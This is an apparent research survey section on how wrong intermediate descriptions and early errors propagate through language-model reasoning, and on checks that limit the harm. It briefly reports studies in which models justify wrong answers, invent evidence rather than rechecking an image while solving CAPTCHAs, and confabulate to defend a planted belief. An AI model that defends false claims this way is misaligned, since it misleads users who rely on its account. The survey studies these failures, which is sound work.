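In post-training, developers can include examples in which the right reply is "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues note that Google did this for Gemma 2 and reported better factuality scores, and that Meta documented similar training for Llama 3.1. The choice of examples matters. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Gekhman and others in which training a model on facts that were new to it first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

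In an article accompanying Kalai and colleagues' paper, OpenAI gave an example of how abstaining can reduce wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but a test that counted only correct answers would have ranked it lower because it gave 2 fewer of those.

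A larger model showed a similar change a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The models in both comparisons also differ in other ways, so training to abstain may not explain all of the improvement.

A model that declines more questions may also give fewer correct answers. Of the two Gemini models, Argon gave two or three fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also ten fewer correct ones. Either Argon declined questions it could have answered, or Carbon knows more. The published rates don't show which.

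Even a model whose confidence perfectly matches its accuracy will give some false descriptions or withhold some true ones. Suppose it can offer a description for each of 100 symbols and is 60% sure of each. If it should answer only when at least 75% sure, it should decline all of them, which avoids 40 false descriptions but also withholds 60 true ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false description does.

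## How a wrong description misleads later steps, and what limits the harm

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it. Once it has written "COC is ethanol", that text includes those words as well as the user's question. Nothing in the text marks them as a guess unless the wording expresses doubt. While the model continues the same reply, its internal values may still contain some information about its uncertainty. Symbol-to-language conversion probably loses much of that information, because it copies the description into a new prompt, where the solver receives it as given.

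Training also gives many models little practice at taking a statement back. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example replies that developers use for post-training. The median count per example was zero in collections of ordinary replies, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models.

### False claims that lead to more false claims

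In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether an early mistake leads a model to write falsehoods that it could otherwise recognise. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" over 95% of the time, before writing out any reasoning. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%, and both always went on to justify their wrong answers.

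In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. On average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims in a new conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. On questions about primes, ChatGPT recognised only 37%.

The answer that exposes a false claim in this test is always "no", so a model that habitually answers "no" could appear to recognize its false claims. That habit can't explain GPT-4's results on flights and senators, because GPT-4 had wrongly answered "yes" to the original questions. On primes it answered "no" to both the original questions and the test questions, so the evidence there is weaker.

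In these replies, the false claims came after the wrong answer and defended it, whereas a false description comes first and leads to later errors. One of ChatGPT's replies to the prompt "Let's think step by step" is closer to the second case. ChatGPT listed three flights from city E when there were only two, then planned its route around the flight that didn't exist. In a separate conversation, it recognized that there was no such flight.

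Reasoning before answering still cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when the claim was presented separately. The drop in error rates suggests that conversion prompts such as "What does the following SMILES represent?" may cause mistakes by asking for a name straight away. A model might name the molecule more accurately if it listed the atoms and bonds first.

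Snowballing also appears in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on long factual replies. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, and the ratio between the two likelihoods rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this happens because a model that doesn't know a topic gets many things wrong about it. Counting only replies that contained both kinds of claim partly controls for this, and the ratio still rose from 1.08 to 1.71. These ratios don't show that the larger models made more false claims in total.

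### Wrong thoughts inserted into a model's reasoning

To test cause and effect more directly, researchers can write something wrong into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted four kinds of text at the start of the reasoning:

- uninformative rambling, such as "Let me break this down step by step" with nothing after it
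- irrelevant reasoning about a completely different question
- misdirecting reasoning about a slightly different question
- incorrect reasoning about the right question, which ends in a wrong answer

Of the types of inserted reasoning, misdirecting reasoning is most similar to a false description. In one example, the question asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, but the inserted text evaluates a similar polynomial at 6. A model that mistakes COC for ethanol likewise answers a question about a different molecule.

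The main tests used five DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked to judge the inserted text, most of them could tell that the first three kinds were unhelpful, and larger models did this better. They were much worse at spotting incorrect reasoning. A model that could recognise unhelpful text couldn't necessarily recover from it. The models normally averaged over 70% on the questions, but in the worst case the inserted text cut a model's accuracy by 92%.

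Larger models were sometimes more easily misled. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that it had carried on with the irrelevant topic in 28 of them. In 29, it had checked the steps within the wrong line of reasoning without noticing that the topic was wrong.

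Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting reasoning, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Instructing the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

A later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), found much better recovery. The researchers tested nine open models on 600 maths problems that all nine had already solved. They changed one part of a model's own reasoning, for example by adding a made-up mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, the majority of continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Science and logic problems gave similar results. Recovery made the reasoning longer. After a made-up fact, it grew by 11% to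 22% in seven of the models, by 66% in the smallest and by 392% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues inserted long stretches of text at the beginning, so the model had no correct reasoning of its own to return to. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step and left the model's earlier reasoning in place. They found that early changes did more harm than late ones. A false description is short, like the made-up fact, but it comes before the solver has done any work.

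Von Recum and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", became more common after most of their changes to the reasoning and seemed to help recovery. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content instead cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 7% or 8%, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Descriptions such as "COC is ethanol" have the same assertive style as the reworded reasoning, so they might discourage a solver from checking them, though the experiment didn't test descriptions.

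### Planted errors and a model's own errors

How far a planted error spreads depends heavily on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Google's Gemma 2 9B, put an error into one step, deleted the later steps and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
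|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The highest rate within BBH, 96.8%, was for geometric shapes, a task in which the model must name the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. This is very close to describing a symbol. The BBH rates may be somewhat too high, because when two people re-examined a sample of cases graded as following the error, they judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them.

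In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. On school maths, the three DeepSeek-R1 models finished their reasoning with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. Without planted errors, this was rare. The paper reports it for at most 1.9% of all questions, which is between 0% and about 11% of the cases where the reasoning was wrong. Errors were planted only in problems the model could solve, which probably makes them easier to overcome than the model's own errors.

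A false description usually comes from something the model doesn't know or has learned badly, so it is more like these natural errors. A model that knows arithmetic can notice that 3 + 4 isn't 6, but it has nothing to check its description of an emoji against if it never learned what the emoji means.

It may also matter who appears to have made the error. Tsui tested 14 models without extended reasoning, placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, the models recovered 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of that difference, and reasoning models showed little difference even without the added word. In symbol-to-language conversion, the description comes back in the user's message, so a solver might question it more readily than one it had just written in its own reasoning.

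But models still miss most natural errors, even in a new message. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had really made, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang's models had to check only one division or one flight, which is much easier than finding an error in a long solution. "Is COC ethanol?" is also a short question, but a model that has learned the wrong name may answer yes.

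### When a description is worth the risk

A simple break-even rule shows how accurate descriptions need to be. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Let a be a model's accuracy on raw symbols, c its accuracy with a correct description, and w its accuracy with a wrong one. If the description is correct with probability p, the model's accuracy with descriptions is:

p × c + (1 − p) × w

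This is higher than a when:

p > (a − w)/(c − w)

The rule assumes that a correct description helps and a wrong one hurts, so that c is above a and w is below it. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | a | c | w | Descriptions must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly understood symbols | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% of the time |
| The same, with less harm from errors | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 33% |
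| Well understood symbols | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 89% |
| The same, with less harm from errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 67% |

For well-understood symbols, a correct description can add only 5 points while a wrong one can subtract 40, so descriptions have to be nearly free of errors. Wang and colleagues warned about this situation.

Each description must be even more accurate when a problem has several symbols. If a puzzle has seven rows of digits and one wrong description spoils it, each description must be right 93% of the time to reach the 60% threshold and 98% of the time to reach the 89% threshold, assuming errors are independent.

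GPT-4's results on digit puzzles give a rough real example. It solved 59.7% from raw digits and 81.6% with descriptions written by code, although the change in format may explain part of that gain. Nobody measured how many it would solve with wrong descriptions. If it solved 30% of those, it would need to describe 58% of the puzzles without an error to match its score from raw digits. If it solved 50%, it would need to describe 31% without an error.

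Jia and Mu's results suggest that the table's third row may be too pessimistic when the solver can still see the original question. In school maths, Gemma kept its right answer 96% of the time after a planted error. If that rate held for well-understood symbols, w would be about 0.86 instead of 0.50, and descriptions would need to be right only 41% of the time. For poorly understood symbols, the BBH rate gives a w of about 0.35 and a threshold of 55%. A model that is good at a task may be able to ignore a bad description if it still has the symbol, but it has little other information to use if the description has replaced the symbol.

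### Keeping the raw symbols in view

Concatenation should therefore help mainly by raising w. It beat substitution on most of the tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, but we don't know how much it raises w, because they didn't score problems with right descriptions separately from those with wrong ones.

A model may not use the original even when it is available. *TuringSpace* (2026) studied models solving interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The models worked from images of the screen. Failures typically began with a wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. They often invented evidence for it instead of checking the image. The analysis seems to cover failed attempts, so it probably leaves out many cases in which a model corrected itself early.

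A model can also explain away a conflict between the original and its false belief. In an experiment from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), the user asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the concept "antibiotic". Even when warned about the true topic, the model reasoned that the user had changed the request to antibiotics and wrote about them. A solver with both COC and "ethanol" in its prompt might similarly decide that COC is another way to write ethanol.

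Long reasoning can make it harder for a model to use its original input, even when it hasn't misdescribed that input. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested how well models could copy a value from their input after reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right value 80.6% of the time when asked directly, but only 40.7% of the time after reasoning, even though the researchers had supplied the exact words that come just before the value. Repeating the raw symbol next to the final question might reduce this problem.

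### Round-trip checks

A round-trip check helps by rejecting wrong descriptions, which raises p among those that remain. With the values in the first row of the table, if 60 of 100 descriptions are correct, using all of them gives an expected 60 right answers, the same as using none. If a check passes 54 of the correct descriptions and 4 of the wrong ones, and the model uses raw symbols for the other 42, the expected number is 54 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 + 42 × 0.6, or about 70.

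Real checks can reject far more than that. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two chemical language models described molecules and then tried to rebuild them from their own descriptions. ChemDFM recovered the exact molecule in 17.0% of cases and LlaSMol in 4.1%. Some of the rejected descriptions may have been true. If 17 of 100 descriptions pass and all 17 are correct, the score in the example would rise only from 60 to about 63.

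Kong and colleagues used the round trip mainly to train models. They rewarded a model when a fixed copy of it was likely to reproduce the original from its description. This improved exact recovery by up to 52% and performance on the main chemical tasks by up to 55%. A model could earn the reward by copying the SMILES string into its description, so the reward also depended on the output having the right format. The experiments don't show whether descriptions that pass the check lead to fewer errors in steps that rely on them.

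### Comparing several descriptions

An easier check is to ask for several descriptions and trust them only if they agree. This can catch guesses that change between attempts, but not a wrong meaning that the model has firmly learned and repeats every time, such as "ethanol" for COC.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models' wrong answers to trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main wrong answer. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

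They then tested a detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Its score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, so agreement among the answers did not help distinguish self-consistent errors from right answers.

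Suppose a model describes 60 of 100 symbols correctly. For another 30, its descriptions are wrong and vary each time, and for the last 10, it gives the same wrong description every time. Comparing the descriptions perfectly would remove the 30, so 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, would be correct. That is more than enough for the poorly understood symbols in the table but too low for the well understood ones in the third row.

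Reasoning before each description may make the remaining errors harder to catch. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one maths test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. The models were also wrong less often, so majority voting didn't become less useful overall. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

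The samples also have to be independent. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't produce an independent sample, because the earlier description is still in the text. Similarly, *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model's answers at several stages of one chain of reasoning tend to be wrong together, because they share most of the same earlier reasoning.

A different model makes a better checker. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal values of the model that had answered, then added those of a second model. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in science, adding Llama 3.1 70B's values raised the detector's score from 0.83 to 0.88. But *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit by Ding which found that confident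 errors recur across models from different companies. For a new emoji or an in-house abbreviation, a second model may be guessing from the same visible clues as the first.

### Solving twice, or describing only after a failure

Another safeguard is to solve the problem once with the description and once without it. If the answers differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is right. A program that always chooses the answer from the raw symbols when the two differ will give that answer every time, so its accuracy is exactly a. To do better, it needs a person, a tool or another model to settle the disagreement. None of the studies discussed here measured how well this works for descriptions of symbols.

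A tool can also take over the later steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on long puzzles about reordering a list. The models solved 17% to 42% of them by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could use an exact solver. The remaining failures came from the exchange between model and solver, including errors in formatting and copying. An exact solver therefore removes mistakes in the later steps but not in the description. If a model passes on a misread row of digits, the solver will work on the wrong puzzle.

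Under the break-even rule, asking for a description works best when it is done only after direct solving has failed. Among those problems a is zero, so a wrong description can't lower the score, and the model keeps every answer it got right from the raw symbols. But it can be hard to know which answers failed. For a digit puzzle, a program can test the model's rule on the worked examples, and a rule that doesn't fit them is certainly wrong. There is no such test for a question about whether a molecule is toxic, and the model's own confidence is an unreliable substitute.

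This approach also lacks a direct test on symbols. A fair test would retry some of the failed problems with a description and others without one, because a retry alone may solve some of them.
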